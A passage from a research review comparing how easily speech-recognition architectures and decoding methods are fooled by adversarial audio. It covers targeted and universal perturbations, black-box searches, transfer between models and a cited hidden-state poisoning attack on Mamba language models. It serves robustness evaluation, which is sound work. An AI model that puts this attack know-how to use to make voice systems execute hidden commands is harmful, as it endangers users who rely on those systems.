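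The signal-to-noise ratios for the LSTMs may overstate the noise that a successful attack needs. The search lowers its limit on the noise only after producing the target, so recordings where it fails keep a loud perturbation. If the averages include these failures, the 14 dB partly reflects the 34% of recordings where the attack failed. With CTC, only 9% of attacks failed, so this problem is probably smaller, and the gap to the transformer is still 17 dB.

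### Why the two attacks disagree

Olivier and Raj call the conflicting results for LSTMs and transformers hard to explain. A successful attack is more informative than a failed one, because it proves that a harmful perturbation exists, whereas a failed attack may mean only that the search missed one.

A perturbation that makes a recogniser output an unrelated sentence also destroys the true transcript. In the targeted attacks by Żelasko and colleagues, the word error rate against the true transcript was above 102% for both recognisers. The Carlini-Wagner attack found such perturbations for every recording on the transformer with attention, at an average of 37 dB. An ideal untargeted attack with the same amount of noise would therefore raise the transformer's word error rate to about 100%. If PGD leaves most of the words intact at that level, it has missed perturbations that exist, and the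 transformers' advantage under PGD is partly due to the weakness of the attack.

The LSTMs' advantage under the Carlini-Wagner attack is harder to judge. The attack may have failed on some recordings because no quiet perturbation exists for them, or because the search got stuck. There is some reason to suspect the search. It failed even where it could use loud perturbations, which is close to one of the warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list. The gradient's long path through the LSTM steps may also have hindered it. Qin and colleagues' attack always succeeded against another LSTM recogniser with an attention decoder, so this combination does not prevent targeted attacks.

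An attacker's changes carry forward through an LSTM's state, which may help an attacker who wants any wrong transcript but hinder one who wants an exact sentence. This would explain why LSTMs are easier to attack with PGD and harder to attack with Carlini-Wagner, but neither study tested it.

The LSTM is harder to control with today's attack methods whatever the cause, but the cause matters a great deal to a developer choosing an encoder. If the LSTM is protected only because the attacker's search is difficult, a better search would remove that protection.

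### Nineteen steps to a chosen sentence

Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, also found the transformer easier to control. They mainly tested whether training on noisy speech helps against attacks, but the versions trained without added noise or speed changes allow a comparison between designs. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for up to 3,000 steps on 300 recordings per model and noted the step at which the attack first produced the target.

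The two recurrent recognisers share an acoustic design, with convolutional, recurrent and fully connected layers followed by an attention decoder. They differ in the number of word pieces in their vocabulary and in their external language model. All the recognisers were trained on the first 100 hours of LibriSpeech's clean training set, though wav2vec 2.0 had already been trained on much more speech.

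| Recogniser | Vocabulary | Language model | Targets produced exactly | Average steps to first success | Perturbation's peak below the speech's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 5,000 word pieces | transformer | 88.3% | 454 | 27.2 dB |
| Recurrent | 1,000 word pieces | recurrent | 98.3% | 107 | 42.0 dB |
| Transformer | 5,000 word pieces | transformer | 100% | 19 | 56.3 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 31 characters | none listed | 100% | 155 | 35.4 dB |

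The attack took 19 steps on average to first produce the target on the transformer, and the final perturbation's peak was 0.15% of the speech's peak. On the recurrent recognisers, it took 107 and 454 steps, and the perturbations' peaks were 0.8% and 4.4%.

The two recurrent recognisers have the same acoustic design but differ by 14.8 dB, slightly more than the 14.3 dB between the quieter of the two and the transformer. Vocabulary and language model can therefore matter as much as the choice of network. The versions trained with augmentation also differed by about 14 dB, so the difference is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Pizzi and colleagues changed the vocabulary and the language model at once, so it is unclear which caused it.

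The best comparison of encoders is between the transformer and the recurrent recogniser that also has 5,000 word pieces and a transformer language model. The gap between them is even larger, at 29 dB, or a factor of 28 in peak amplitude, which strengthens the case that the network itself makes a difference. But the two recognisers still differ in other ways. Pizzi and colleagues replaced the decoder along with the encoder, and they describe the transformer as relying more on pretrained parts than the recurrent recognisers, which were built on few.

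Pizzi and colleagues found no clear link between a recogniser's accuracy on normal speech and the success of the attack. Without an attack, the transformer got 9.90% of words wrong, the two recurrent recognisers got 8.18% and 9.23% wrong, and wav2vec 2.0 got 3.11% wrong. The attack succeeded every time on both the transformer and wav2vec 2.0, the least and most accurate of the four.

wav2vec 2.0 also has a transformer encoder, yet its perturbations were louder than those for one of the recurrent recognisers. "Transformers need less noise" is therefore not a general rule, even for this attack. In the tests by Olivier and Raj, by contrast, all three wav2vec 2.0 models needed less noise than either LSTM.

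The two studies are also not fully independent, because both used models from SpeechBrain, and Pizzi and colleagues ran the attack code that Olivier and Raj had released. If this code works poorly on SpeechBrain's recurrent recognisers, both studies would overstate how hard recurrent networks are to fool. Testing a different implementation of the attack on recognisers from another toolkit would give stronger evidence than a third study with the same software.

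### Attacks without gradients

Attacks that don't use gradients help to separate robustness from gradient masking. If LSTMs and transformers differ in measured robustness only because the gradients of one are more useful to an attacker, the difference should shrink under these attacks.

The genetic attack keeps a population of perturbations, measures how much each one raises the loss on the true transcript, and combines the best ones into new candidates. Olivier and Raj ran it for 2,000 rounds with a limit on perturbation size that gave an average signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. The word error rate rose by 18 and 20 percentage points on the two LSTMs, by 15 and 17 on the two transformers without pretraining, and by 7 to 13 on the wav2vec 2.0 models. The LSTMs did slightly worse, as they did under PGD, but their gap from the transformers without pretraining is small for a test on 100 recordings.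 The attack was also weak. Its inventors had designed it for a task with ten possible labels, and Olivier and Raj used it only to cause errors because they considered forcing a full target sentence much harder.

Their test of the Kenansville attack, which removes a recording's weakest frequencies, provides even less evidence about the encoder. The attack had little effect on any recogniser at signal-to-noise ratios above 20 dB, and below that level people could easily hear the change. Olivier and Raj suspect that it works better on poor-quality speech, which is already difficult to recognise, than on LibriSpeech's clean recordings.

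Yang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Closed-Model Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Modeling*, compared a recurrent transducer (with five LSTM layers in its encoder and two in its prediction network), a Conformer and a recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0. They used 2,000 recordings from a LibriSpeech development set and allowed each attack at most 10,000 queries to the recogniser. The noise was loud, with about a third of the speech's amplitude (a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB).

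One of their attacks was evolutionary, like the genetic attack. The other estimated the gradient from the recogniser's outputs. To do this, the attacker moves the recording a small distance β in a random direction u and measures the change in the loss f:

estimated gradient = [f(x + βu) − f(x)] / β × u

If the loss rises from 5.00 to 5.02 when β is 0.01, the estimated slope in that direction is 2. One estimate gives almost no information about the other directions, and a recording has one direction for each sample. The attack therefore uses a separate network to search in a more compact representation of the sound.

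The table gives the share of attacks that made each recogniser write "open the door".

| Attack | LSTM transducer | Conformer | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | 93.2% | 91.2% | 93.6% |
| Estimated gradient | 75.2% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

For each attack, the three recognisers are within 2.4 percentage points of each other. The untargeted attacks raised the word error rate by about 23 points on average, while random noise of the same strength raised it by only about 0.4 points. The Conformer again did slightly better than the other two. Yang and colleagues suggest that its convolutional layers explain this small advantage, but they didn't test the same model without those layers.

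These results fit the idea that the large gaps in the white-box studies come from gradients, but they don't prove it, because a test with loud noise can hide differences that would appear with quiet noise. If one recogniser fails at 30 dB and another at 15 dB, both will fail at 10 dB. The target was also a single short command, the recognisers used different decoding methods, and the second attack took its compact representation from wav2vec 2.0, one of the systems under attack.

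### A wider range of recognisers

Each study tested only a few recognisers, so it is easy to mistake one model's behaviour for that of its whole family. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) ran the same untargeted PGD attack on a larger set of recognisers, at signal-to-noise ratios of 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB. For each recogniser, it subtracted the error rate on clean speech from the error rate under attack and averaged the differences over the four noise levels.

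On LibriSpeech, the word error rate of the recurrent DeepSpeech model rose by 62.9 percentage points. Among recognisers with transformer-type encoders, the increase ranged from 43.6 points for Whisper large to 106.4 for SpeechT5, a transformer encoder-decoder. DeepSpeech therefore ranked in the middle of the group, not at the bottom as the earlier PGD results would suggest.

Most of these recognisers differ from DeepSpeech in several ways. The closest match is the base version of wav2vec 2.0, which has 95 million weights to DeepSpeech's 86 million. Both use CTC, and Shah and colleagues list 960 hours of training data for each. The error rate of wav2vec 2.0 rose by 53.6 points, about 9 fewer than DeepSpeech's. On TED talks, it rose by only 19.9 points, compared with 51.5 for DeepSpeech. This comparison supports the finding that transformers resist PGD better, but wav2vec 2.0 also had self-supervised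 pretraining, which DeepSpeech lacked.

Subtracting the clean error rate also makes recognisers that are already inaccurate look harder to fool. DeepSpeech got 38.0% of words wrong on TED talks before any attack, so an attack that made every word wrong, without adding extra words, would raise its error rate by only 62 points. The same result would raise the error rate of wav2vec 2.0, which started at 18.8%, by about 81 points. The real difference between the two on TED talks may therefore be larger than it appears.

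### State-space encoders

State-space models are a newer kind of network that brings back recurrence. In its simplest form, a state-space layer calculates

xₖ = A xₖ₋₁ + B uₖ and yₖ = C xₖ

Here uₖ is the input at step k, xₖ is the hidden state, yₖ is the output, and A, B and C are tables of numbers. The state passes from step to step as in an LSTM, but without a nonlinear function in between, which makes the calculation easier to run in parallel. The tables stay the same for every input in early versions such as S4, but in Mamba, a later version, B, C and the size of the time step depend on the current input.

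None of the speech comparisons above includes a state-space encoder. The closest evidence comes from images. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) fed handwritten digits to five kinds of state-space model one pixel at a time, as sequences of 784 steps. Without any defence, Mamba classified 25.5% of the digits correctly under a ten-step PGD attack, while the other four classified 3.7% to 9.5% correctly. Qi and colleagues suggest that Mamba's flexible structure helps it resist attacks.

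The same study also used a stronger test, AutoAttack, which combines two improved versions of PGD with an attack that searches for small perturbations and one that uses no gradients. It reduced the accuracy of all five models to below 0.3%, and Mamba's to 0.09%, so Mamba's lead under PGD did not come from greater robustness. On small colour photographs, Mamba had no lead even under PGD.

In a more extreme case from the same table, an S4 model trained on PGD examples classified 99.9% of digits correctly under PGD, but only 53% of unaltered digits and 0.3% under AutoAttack. A test with PGD alone would have made it look almost perfectly robust. These image results show how easily a comparison based on one attack can rank sequence models wrongly, though they don't predict how a state-space speech recogniser would behave.

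An attacker can also target the recurrent state itself. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) describes text that overwrites a Mamba language model's hidden state, so that the model loses information from earlier in its input. A speech encoder with the same kind of state might have a similar weakness, but the experiment used only text.

### What a hundred recordings can show

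Because the Carlini-Wagner attack takes thousands of steps per recording, researchers often test it on small samples. If an attack succeeds on a share p of n recordings, the standard error of that share is

√( p × (1 − p) / n )

For 66% of 100 recordings, this is 4.7 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about twice as far in each direction. The Wilson interval, a version that also works near 0% and 100%, gives these ranges for the white-box results:

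| Recogniser and study | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention, Olivier and Raj | 66 of 100 | 56–75% |
| LSTM with CTC, Olivier and Raj | 91 of 100 | 84–95% |
| Either transformer without pretraining, Olivier and Raj | 100 of 100 | 96–100% |
| Recurrent, 5,000 word pieces, Pizzi and colleagues | 265 of 300 | 84–91% |
| Recurrent, 1,000 word pieces, Pizzi and colleagues | 295 of 300 | 96–99% |
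| Transformer, Pizzi and colleagues | 300 of 300 | 99–100% |

The LSTM with attention was clearly harder to control than the transformers under this attack. The evidence is weaker for the LSTM with CTC, whose interval ends just below that of the transformers. Pizzi and colleagues' second recurrent recogniser and their transformer had nearly the same success rate, because the attack failed on only five recordings. They differed in the number of steps and the loudness of the perturbation. A study would need about 960 recordings to estimate a success rate of 66% to within three percentage points.

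These intervals also assume that the recordings are a random sample, but Żelasko and colleagues used the first 100 in the test set. LibriSpeech stores recordings by speaker, and the set contains 2,620 recordings by 40 speakers, an average of about 65 each. The 100 recordings therefore probably come from only a few people, and the results could be different for other voices.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

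To find out whether the encoder makes a recogniser easier to fool, researchers would have to change the encoder and keep the rest as similar as possible. The studies above suggest the following requirements:

- Train the recognisers on the same speech, with the same pretraining, data augmentation and label smoothing.
- Use the same input features, output vocabulary, decoding method and language model.
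- Match the number of weights and the accuracy on normal speech, or test several sizes of each design to find out how much these matter.
- Attack the same recordings with the same target sentences, and include several hundred recordings from many speakers.
- Apply the same noise limit to every recogniser, or report how loud each successful perturbation was.
- Use both targeted and untargeted attacks, including at least one without gradients.
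- Train each design several times from different random starting points.

The number of steps and the step size need more care. Olivier and Raj used the same settings for every recogniser, which may favour some designs. Żelasko and colleagues tuned their targeted attack for each recogniser, which gives each attack a better chance of success, but they also changed the noise limit. A better approach is to fix the noise limit, tune the attack separately for each recogniser, and add steps until the results stop changing.

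Researchers also have to combine the results of several attacks correctly. Suppose one attack fools a recogniser on recordings 1 to 60 out of 100 and another fools it on recordings 41 to 100. Each attack alone leaves 40 recordings correct, so the recogniser seems to be 40% robust. But an attacker who can choose between the two attacks for each recording succeeds on all 100, so the recogniser's robustness to the pair is zero.

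*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) uses this stricter count for tasks such as keyword spotting and speaker identification. It applies four attacks to the full test set at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, each with 50 steps and two restarts. A recording counts as robust only if the model gets it right under all four. The equivalent for speech recognition would be to calculate the word error rate from the worst transcript that any attack produces for each recording.

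Of the three white-box studies, Olivier and Raj's comes closest to a fair comparison of encoders, because it matches the training data and the decoding method. But it tested only one ready-made recogniser for each combination, so a difference between two training runs could be mistaken for a difference between LSTMs and transformers.

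## Does the decoding method matter: HMM, CTC, attention or transducer?

The decoding method affects how easily an attacker can fool a recogniser, but which method is safest varies between experiments. A single sound designed to turn every recording into the same short phrase almost always works against attention decoders, while CTC resists it. When the attacker computes new noise for each recording, attention decoders are harder to control than CTC. There is little evidence that an HMM search protects against either kind of attack.

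### One sound for every recording

The best evidence on universal attacks comes from *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (Lu, Han and colleagues at Google, 2021). It compares an attention model, a transducer and a CTC model, all built around the same kind of encoder, a small 16-layer Conformer. The paper calls the attention model LAS, although only its decoder is recurrent. All three models were trained on the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech, output the same 1,000 word pieces and had about 9 to 10 million weights. On the clean test set, the word error rate was 4.9% for the attention model, 2.6% for the transducer and 3.6% for the CTC model.

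The attack looks for one four-second perturbation δ that gives the target text y* for any recording x:

minimise over δ the sum over recordings x of L(T(δ, x), y*)

T is how the attacker applies the perturbation. An added perturbation overlaps the first four seconds of speech, while a prepended one plays before the recording and leaves the speech unchanged. Lu and colleagues let the perturbation be as loud as the 16-bit format allows because they wanted to know whether such sounds exist, not whether an attacker could hide them.

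The table gives the share of the 2,620 clean test recordings for which the attack produced exactly the target text.

| Perturbation and target | Attention | Transducer | CTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added, empty transcript | 99.35% | 14.66% | 3.28% |
| Added, "thank you" | 98.74% | 1.85% | 0% |
| Prepended, empty transcript | 99.54% | 41.18% | 1.26% |
| Prepended, "thank you" | 99.92% | 35.65% | 0% |

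Attacks on the attention model also succeeded with much quieter sounds. The prepended perturbations peaked at 3% of the speech's amplitude when the target was an empty transcript and 7% when it was "thank you". Against the transducer, the prepended perturbations were almost as loud as the speech, and those added to the speech itself peaked at twice its amplitude. When Lu and colleagues limited the amplitude of the transducer's prepended perturbation to 2,000 on the 16-bit scale, the success rate for the empty transcript fell from 41.18% to 3.32%.

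The attack works best with short, common phrases. On the attention model, a prepended perturbation produced "to be or not to be" for 66.87% of recordings, but extending the target with "that is the question" reduced this to 1.57%. The attack never produced a long target sentence about Sisyphus. An attacker could therefore use this method to silence a recogniser or insert a brief command, but not to produce a whole paragraph.

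The three models rank in the same order when only silence is added. Four seconds of digital silence before each recording raised the attention model's word error rate from 4.9% to 11.9% and the transducer's from 2.6% to 4.5%, but left the CTC model's at 3.6%. The attention model may therefore be vulnerable partly because it has trouble with long lead-ins in general, a problem an attacker can make much worse.

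### Why four seconds can override the rest

Suppose an encoder turns a ten-second recording into 250 vectors, and an added perturbation covers the first 100. If each word is one token, an attention decoder makes three decisions to output "thank you": "thank", "you" and the end-of-sentence marker. For each decision it takes a weighted average of all 250 vectors, and the perturbation can draw nearly all the weight to the first 100. The decoder stops after the end marker, so it doesn't transcribe the speech in the other 150.

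Lu and colleagues plotted the attention weights for an attacked recording and found that the decoder attended only to the beginning of the audio, produced the target and stopped.

CTC has no end marker, so the attack must make each of the remaining 150 vectors produce a blank. Even if it succeeded 99% of the time on each vector, independently of the others, it would blank all 150 only 22% of the time. If it needed only three decisions to go its way, at the same 99% each, it would succeed 97% of the time. The Conformer's self-attention does let noise at the start affect later vectors, but evidently not enough to suppress the speech in them.

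A transducer also has to step through every vector, which explains why added noise usually failed against it. For the empty transcript, added noise succeeded much less often once recordings were longer than the four-second perturbation. Prepended noise worked about equally well at all lengths. Lu and colleagues suggest that it pushes the transducer's recurrent network into a bad state before the speech begins, so that the alignment fails. They think CTC is resistant because its choice of symbol at one step doesn't affect the next.

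Both explanations fit the results, but neither has been tested separately. Replacing the transducer's recurrent prediction network with a lookup table over the last few tokens would remove the long-lasting state. If prepended noise then stopped working, the explanation based on that state would be much stronger. Evidence on transducers is generally thin. Olivier and Raj left them out because their toolkit offered no pretrained one, and Yang and colleagues' black-box test included one but used noise too loud to reveal small differences. Researchers have since used prepended sounds against Whisper, which also has an attention decoder.

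### Any error instead of a chosen phrase

CTC's advantage disappears when the attacker wants to cause any errors rather than a specific transcript. Lu and colleagues also computed untargeted universal perturbations for the same three models. On LibriSpeech's clean test set, the word error rate rose to 76.0% for the attention model, 87.5% for the transducer and 106.1% for CTC. On the harder test set, the rates were 100.5%, 100.6% and 121.2%, respectively.

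The recogniser that almost never wrote the attacker's phrase therefore made the most mistakes. The models were the same in both tests, so the reversal must come from the attacker's goal. CTC can write a token at every time step, so four seconds of speech-like noise leave room for many invented words, and its error rate above 100% means it inserted some. An attention decoder can skip some of the noise. This difference is a likely explanation, but Lu and colleagues didn't break the errors down by type.

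### New noise for each recording

Olivier and Raj compared attention with CTC more directly than any other study here. Their attention recognisers were trained with a CTC loss on the encoder as well as the usual loss on the decoder. To get a CTC recogniser, they removed the decoder and read the text from the encoder. Each pair of recognisers therefore shares encoder weights, so a difference between the two can't come from separate training runs of the encoder.

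The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 66% of recordings when the LSTM used attention and 91% when it used CTC, and its perturbations were about 2.8 times as large with attention. It always succeeded on the transformer, but its perturbations were still 1.4 times as large with attention. Attention models also made fewer errors than CTC models under PGD.

Olivier and Raj suggest that attention models are harder to attack simply because they are deeper, which can mask gradients. They think the Carlini-Wagner attack's success on the transformer with attention supports this, because that attack is good at overcoming gradient masking.

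The results of their genetic attack, which uses no gradients, also fit the depth explanation. On both the LSTM and the transformer, the attack raised the word error rate by two to three percentage points more with attention than with CTC. Attention therefore had no advantage, though the differences are too small to show that CTC is safer. Varying the number of decoder layers while keeping the encoder fixed would test the depth explanation directly.

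### How both findings can hold

The attacker faces a different problem in each study. A universal perturbation has to work on speech the attacker has never heard, and when Lu and colleagues add it to the speech, it covers only the first four seconds. The easiest solution is to make the recogniser ignore the speech, which an attention decoder can do by attending to other parts of the input and stopping early.

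An attacker who targets one recording knows all of it and can change every sample. Having to alter the output at every CTC step is much less of an obstacle in this case, because the loss directly provides a gradient for each step. With an attention decoder, the gradient also has to pass through the decoder. The attention weights and the effect of recording length give some support to the first half of this account, but the second half is still a conjecture.

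Another possible reason is that an attention decoder's mistakes affect the words it writes next. When the target is "open the front door", the attacker computes the loss for "front" as if the decoder had already written "open the". If it writes "open a" instead, the probabilities for the rest of the sentence change. This dependence can help a universal attack, because a wrong start leads the decoder away from the speech, but it can spoil the rest of the target when the attacker wants an exact sentence.

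If compounding errors in the attention decoder were the main obstacle, failed attacks on attention models should miss the target by more than failed attacks on CTC models. A rough calculation from Olivier and Raj's averages shows no sign of this. On the LSTM with attention, 34% of attacks failed and the target WER over all recordings was 16.98%, so failed attacks got about half the words wrong on average. With CTC, 9% of attacks failed and the target WER was 4.63%, which again gives about half. The calculation treats all targets as equally long and includes only nine failed attacks on CTC.

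### Recognisers with two outputs

Some recognisers keep both a CTC output and an attention decoder on one encoder. Papers call them "hybrid CTC/attention" models, though they contain no HMM. The recogniser scores a possible transcript y with

score(y) = λ × CTC score(y) + (1 − λ) × attention score(y)

At λ = 1 the model uses only CTC, and at λ = 0 only attention. In *Hear No Evil*, Das and Chau (2022) fine-tuned such a model with a Conformer encoder on about 260,000 Common Voice recordings in US and Indian accents. They varied λ and attacked about 1,000 test recordings with targeted PGD, using meaningless Latin-style text as the targets. The table gives the target WER, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

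| Training | Output in use | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | attention | 93.35% | 72.31% | 49.79% |
| CTC only | CTC | 37.53% | 15.19% | 7.14% |
| Both, equal weight | both | 61.55% | 37.49% | 20.40% |
| Both, equal weight | attention | 99.95% | 81.29% | 63.29% |

The attack had more control over the CTC model after 500 steps than over the attention model after 2,000. Combining the two outputs made the recogniser easier to control than using attention alone, because the attacker could use the CTC score to move the combined result towards the target. Reducing the CTC weight to 0.3 in both training and transcription didn't help, and the target WER after 2,000 steps was 19.22%. But training with CTC and then dropping it for transcription made the recogniser more resistant than attention-only training did.

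Das and Chau suggest, but didn't test, that CTC's "peaky" outputs are the cause. CTC models tend to produce short bursts of near-certainty about a symbol, separated by blanks, so an attacker may be able to create very confident scores for the wrong symbols.

The attention decoder slowed the attack, but the experiment doesn't show that it would have stopped it, because the attack's target WER was still falling at the end, from 57.57% after 1,500 steps to 49.79% after 2,000. The limit also allowed noise that a listener would hear. For five seconds of speech of typical loudness, on an amplitude scale from −1 to 1, it would allow a signal-to-noise ratio of about 17 dB.

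The attacker also used the same λ as the recogniser, so when the recogniser ran without CTC, the attack left out the CTC loss too. An attacker with the original weights could keep the CTC loss as an extra guide for the shared encoder. This might speed up the attack on the attention decoder, but Das and Chau didn't try it.

### Damage in the shared encoder

*Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues, 2020) also describes an attack on a model with both CTC and attention outputs, but one meant only to cause errors. The attack takes a single FGSM step, using the gradient of the CTC loss, the attention loss or a mixture of the two. It changes the extracted features instead of the audio, so the altered features may not correspond to any real sound.

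The attack computed the attention loss over short windows of the transcript instead of all tokens at once, because summing over the whole sentence might blur the noise. On a synthetic recording of the Peter Piper tongue twister, noise from the attention loss made 54.3% of characters wrong, compared with 41.3% for the CTC loss and 34.8% for an equal mixture of the two. This result comes from one sentence, with window settings chosen for it, so it is weak evidence of which loss is better for an attacker in general.

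Their test on TED talks is more informative. Noise computed from the attention loss alone raised the word error rate from 22.8% to 89.1% when the recogniser used only its attention decoder. When CTC and attention had equal weight in decoding, the rate rose from 18.6% to 89.9%. CTC made the recogniser more accurate on normal speech but gave no protection, although the attack had not used the CTC loss.

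The noise had probably damaged the encoder's vectors, which both outputs use. Olivier and Raj saw the same effect in the other direction on their LSTM. PGD noise computed on the CTC output also ruined the attention decoder's transcripts, although Carlini-Wagner noise rarely made that decoder produce the target sentence. An attacker who only wants errors can therefore cause them largely by damaging the encoder's vectors, whatever the decoding method. Producing an exact sentence depends more on how the decoder uses those vectors.

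Kürzinger and colleagues also found that attention errors don't always spread. In one test, they aimed the noise at three tokens near the start of a sentence about a present for Christina. The recogniser wrote "any game christian out priasant and it was beautiful", getting several words in the first half wrong but the ending right. On the TED talks, most errors were substitutions. The model rarely repeated words in a loop or dropped part of a sentence, which are the usual signs that an attention decoder has lost its position in the audio.

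### Would an HMM search help?

An HMM recogniser has two features that might make it harder to fool. The first is its dictionary and language model. A CTC model that writes letters can get a word wrong because of one changed letter, as in misspellings like "priasant" that the Houdini attack caused. A recogniser with a dictionary can only write words that are in it, so the noise has to make a different word or sequence of words score higher than the right one, which should take a larger change.

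This protection applies mainly to small, random-looking errors. The attacker's target sentence consists of ordinary words, so the dictionary allows it. The language model may give the true sentence a higher probability, but small gains for the target over hundreds of frames can outweigh that advantage. A dictionary also turns spelling errors into real words, which makes a successful attack harder for a reader to spot.

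Kürzinger and colleagues' results give little reason to rely on a language model as a defence. When they added a neural language model to the combined CTC and attention scores, the word error rate under attack was 92.2%, compared with 89.9% without it. The high weight they gave the language model may have made the result worse, and a neural model that scores sentences differs from an HMM's search graph. Still, the recogniser failed even though its scoring strongly favoured plausible English.

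Second, an attacker may need a target HMM state for every frame, but forced alignment supplies these automatically, as the psychoacoustic attack on Kaldi showed. The frame scores may even help the attacker, because the gradient doesn't have to pass through a decoder that depends on its own earlier output.

Newer hybrid recognisers can spare the attacker the alignment altogether. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, attacked one built with K2, a toolkit that can compute gradients through the HMM graph. Its training loss, lattice-free MMI (maximum mutual information), compares two totals:

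loss = −log( total score of all paths that give the target text / total score of all competing and target paths )

Like the CTC loss, this covers every alignment of the target, so the attacker doesn't have to pick one. It also makes the paths that lead to other texts less likely.

### The closest tests of HMM against end-to-end decoding

Only one of the experiments here ran the same attack on the same recordings against both a hybrid HMM recogniser and one without an HMM. Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2018), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, attacked a Kaldi model and DeepSpeech using 100 recordings from Common Voice. Their attack needs only the recogniser's transcript. It starts with 100 noisy copies of a recording and combines and mutates the best ones for up to 50 rounds. It scores each copy on how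 close its MFCCs are to those of the original recording and how far its transcript is from the original transcript. A targeted attack replaces the second score with the transcript's closeness to the target text.

The paper reports increases in word error rate of up to 980%. This is a relative figure, and the paper's "word error rate" appears to be the number of wrong words per recording. By this measure, DeepSpeech averaged 0.5 and Kaldi 1.0 on unaltered speech. The table gives the results for the two versions of the evolutionary search.

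| Attack and measure | Kaldi | DeepSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, simple search (MOGA): wrong words | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| Untargeted, NSGA-II: wrong words | 4.68 | 3.7 |
| Targeted, simple search (MOGA): words away from target | 3.33 | 2.14 |
| Targeted, NSGA-II: words away from target | 3.33 | 1.5 |

Neither recogniser is clearly more robust in the untargeted test, because their order depends on the search method. In the targeted test, DeepSpeech came closer to the target both times. The text of the paper gives different distances, 1.83 words for Kaldi and 1.0 for DeepSpeech, but DeepSpeech is still closer. The targeted results are weak evidence that the HMM recogniser was harder to control.

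The attack also had no fixed noise limit. The altered recordings had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.98 with the originals for both recognisers. If this correlation compares waveforms and the noise is unrelated to the speech, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 12 to 14 dB, and the noise would be clearly audible. The two recognisers differ in both their encoders and their decoding, so even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of the HMM.

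For white-box attacks, the most closely matched comparison comes from two papers by overlapping teams at Johns Hopkins University. Joshi and colleagues tested their hybrid recogniser, which has a Conformer encoder, on the same 100 LibriSpeech recordings as Żelasko and colleagues. They also used the same noise limits and seven-step PGD, with target phrases from the same training set. The table gives the higher of the word error rates under FGSM and PGD.

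| Recogniser | No attack | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid HMM, Conformer encoder | 4.5% | 6.4% | 25.9% | 63.6% | 95.7% |
| Espresso, attention, transformer encoder | 4.4% | 4.7% | 10.2% | 65.3% | 108.0% |
| DeepSpeech 2, CTC, recurrent encoder | 10.9% | 15.2% | 46.4% | 97.5% | 111.5% |

The hybrid and Espresso recognisers are almost equally accurate on normal speech, so comparing them is more useful than the comparison with DeepSpeech 2. At a limit of 0.001, the hybrid made about two and a half times as many errors as Espresso, but at 0.01 they made nearly the same number. The HMM search therefore gave no visible protection beyond that of an attention decoder, although the two systems' encoders and training losses also differ.

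The hybrid is also more vulnerable than the seven-step attack suggests. When Joshi and colleagues ran PGD for 500 steps at a limit of 0.01, its word error rate rose from 63.6% to 97.81%, and its target WER fell from above 90% to 40.71%. When they added slight random noise to the input as a defence, the attack worked better, and the target WER fell to 16.37%. This suggests that the attack had got stuck on the undefended recogniser, so 40.71% probably still overstates its resistance.

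No published study appears to have compared a hybrid and an end-to-end recogniser with matching encoders under the same white-box attack, using the same recordings and noise limits. The simplest such study would extend Olivier and Raj's design by putting an HMM output, a CTC output and an attention decoder on one encoder and attacking each in turn.

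## Does an attack built on one recogniser work on another?

An attack that makes one recogniser output a sentence chosen by the attacker rarely works on a separately trained recogniser, even one with the same architecture. It works much more often if both recognisers come from the same pretrained model. Attacks that only cause errors are more likely to work on other recognisers, and in a 2026 study such attacks made private versions of public models almost useless.

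### Why private recognisers depend on transfer

Most of the attacks described so far need the recogniser's weights, which commercial providers usually keep secret. An attacker can still query the service and adjust the noise based on its output, but Abdullah and colleagues estimated in 2020 that this takes hundreds of thousands of queries for a single recording. Most services charge for each query, so it is cheaper to compute the attack on a public model and send the result to the private one. If this works reliably, keeping the weights secret gives little protection.

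Attacks on one image classifier often work on others, even very different ones. Speech is harder partly because a transcript takes many decisions, while an image classifier makes only one. "Open the front door" needs 20 CTC symbols. If a perturbation computed on one recogniser produced each intended symbol on a second recogniser 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would produce the whole sentence only 12% of the time. An attacker who wants any error has much better odds. If each symbol goes wrong only 10% of the time, at least one of the 20 goes wrong 88% of the time. Real symbols aren't independent, but the experiments below also show that causing any error on a second recogniser is easier than producing a chosen sentence.

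Making the perturbation quieter also makes an attack less likely to transfer. The Carlini-Wagner attack shrinks the perturbation until the recogniser only just outputs the target words, so a second recogniser that needs slightly more evidence for those words will not output them.

### Nine copies of one recogniser

Abdullah and colleagues tested transfer under conditions that should have favoured the attacker. They trained copies of Mozilla's DeepSpeech on LibriSpeech that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices in training. They selected 98 test recordings that all the copies transcribed correctly, and ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on one copy for 1,000 steps with 11 target phrases, such as "open the door" and "text mom i need money".

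The attacks produced 17,243 altered recordings that worked on the copy they were built on, some with quiet noise and some with loud noise. None made another copy produce the target phrase, and the phrase never appeared among the other copies' ten most likely transcripts.

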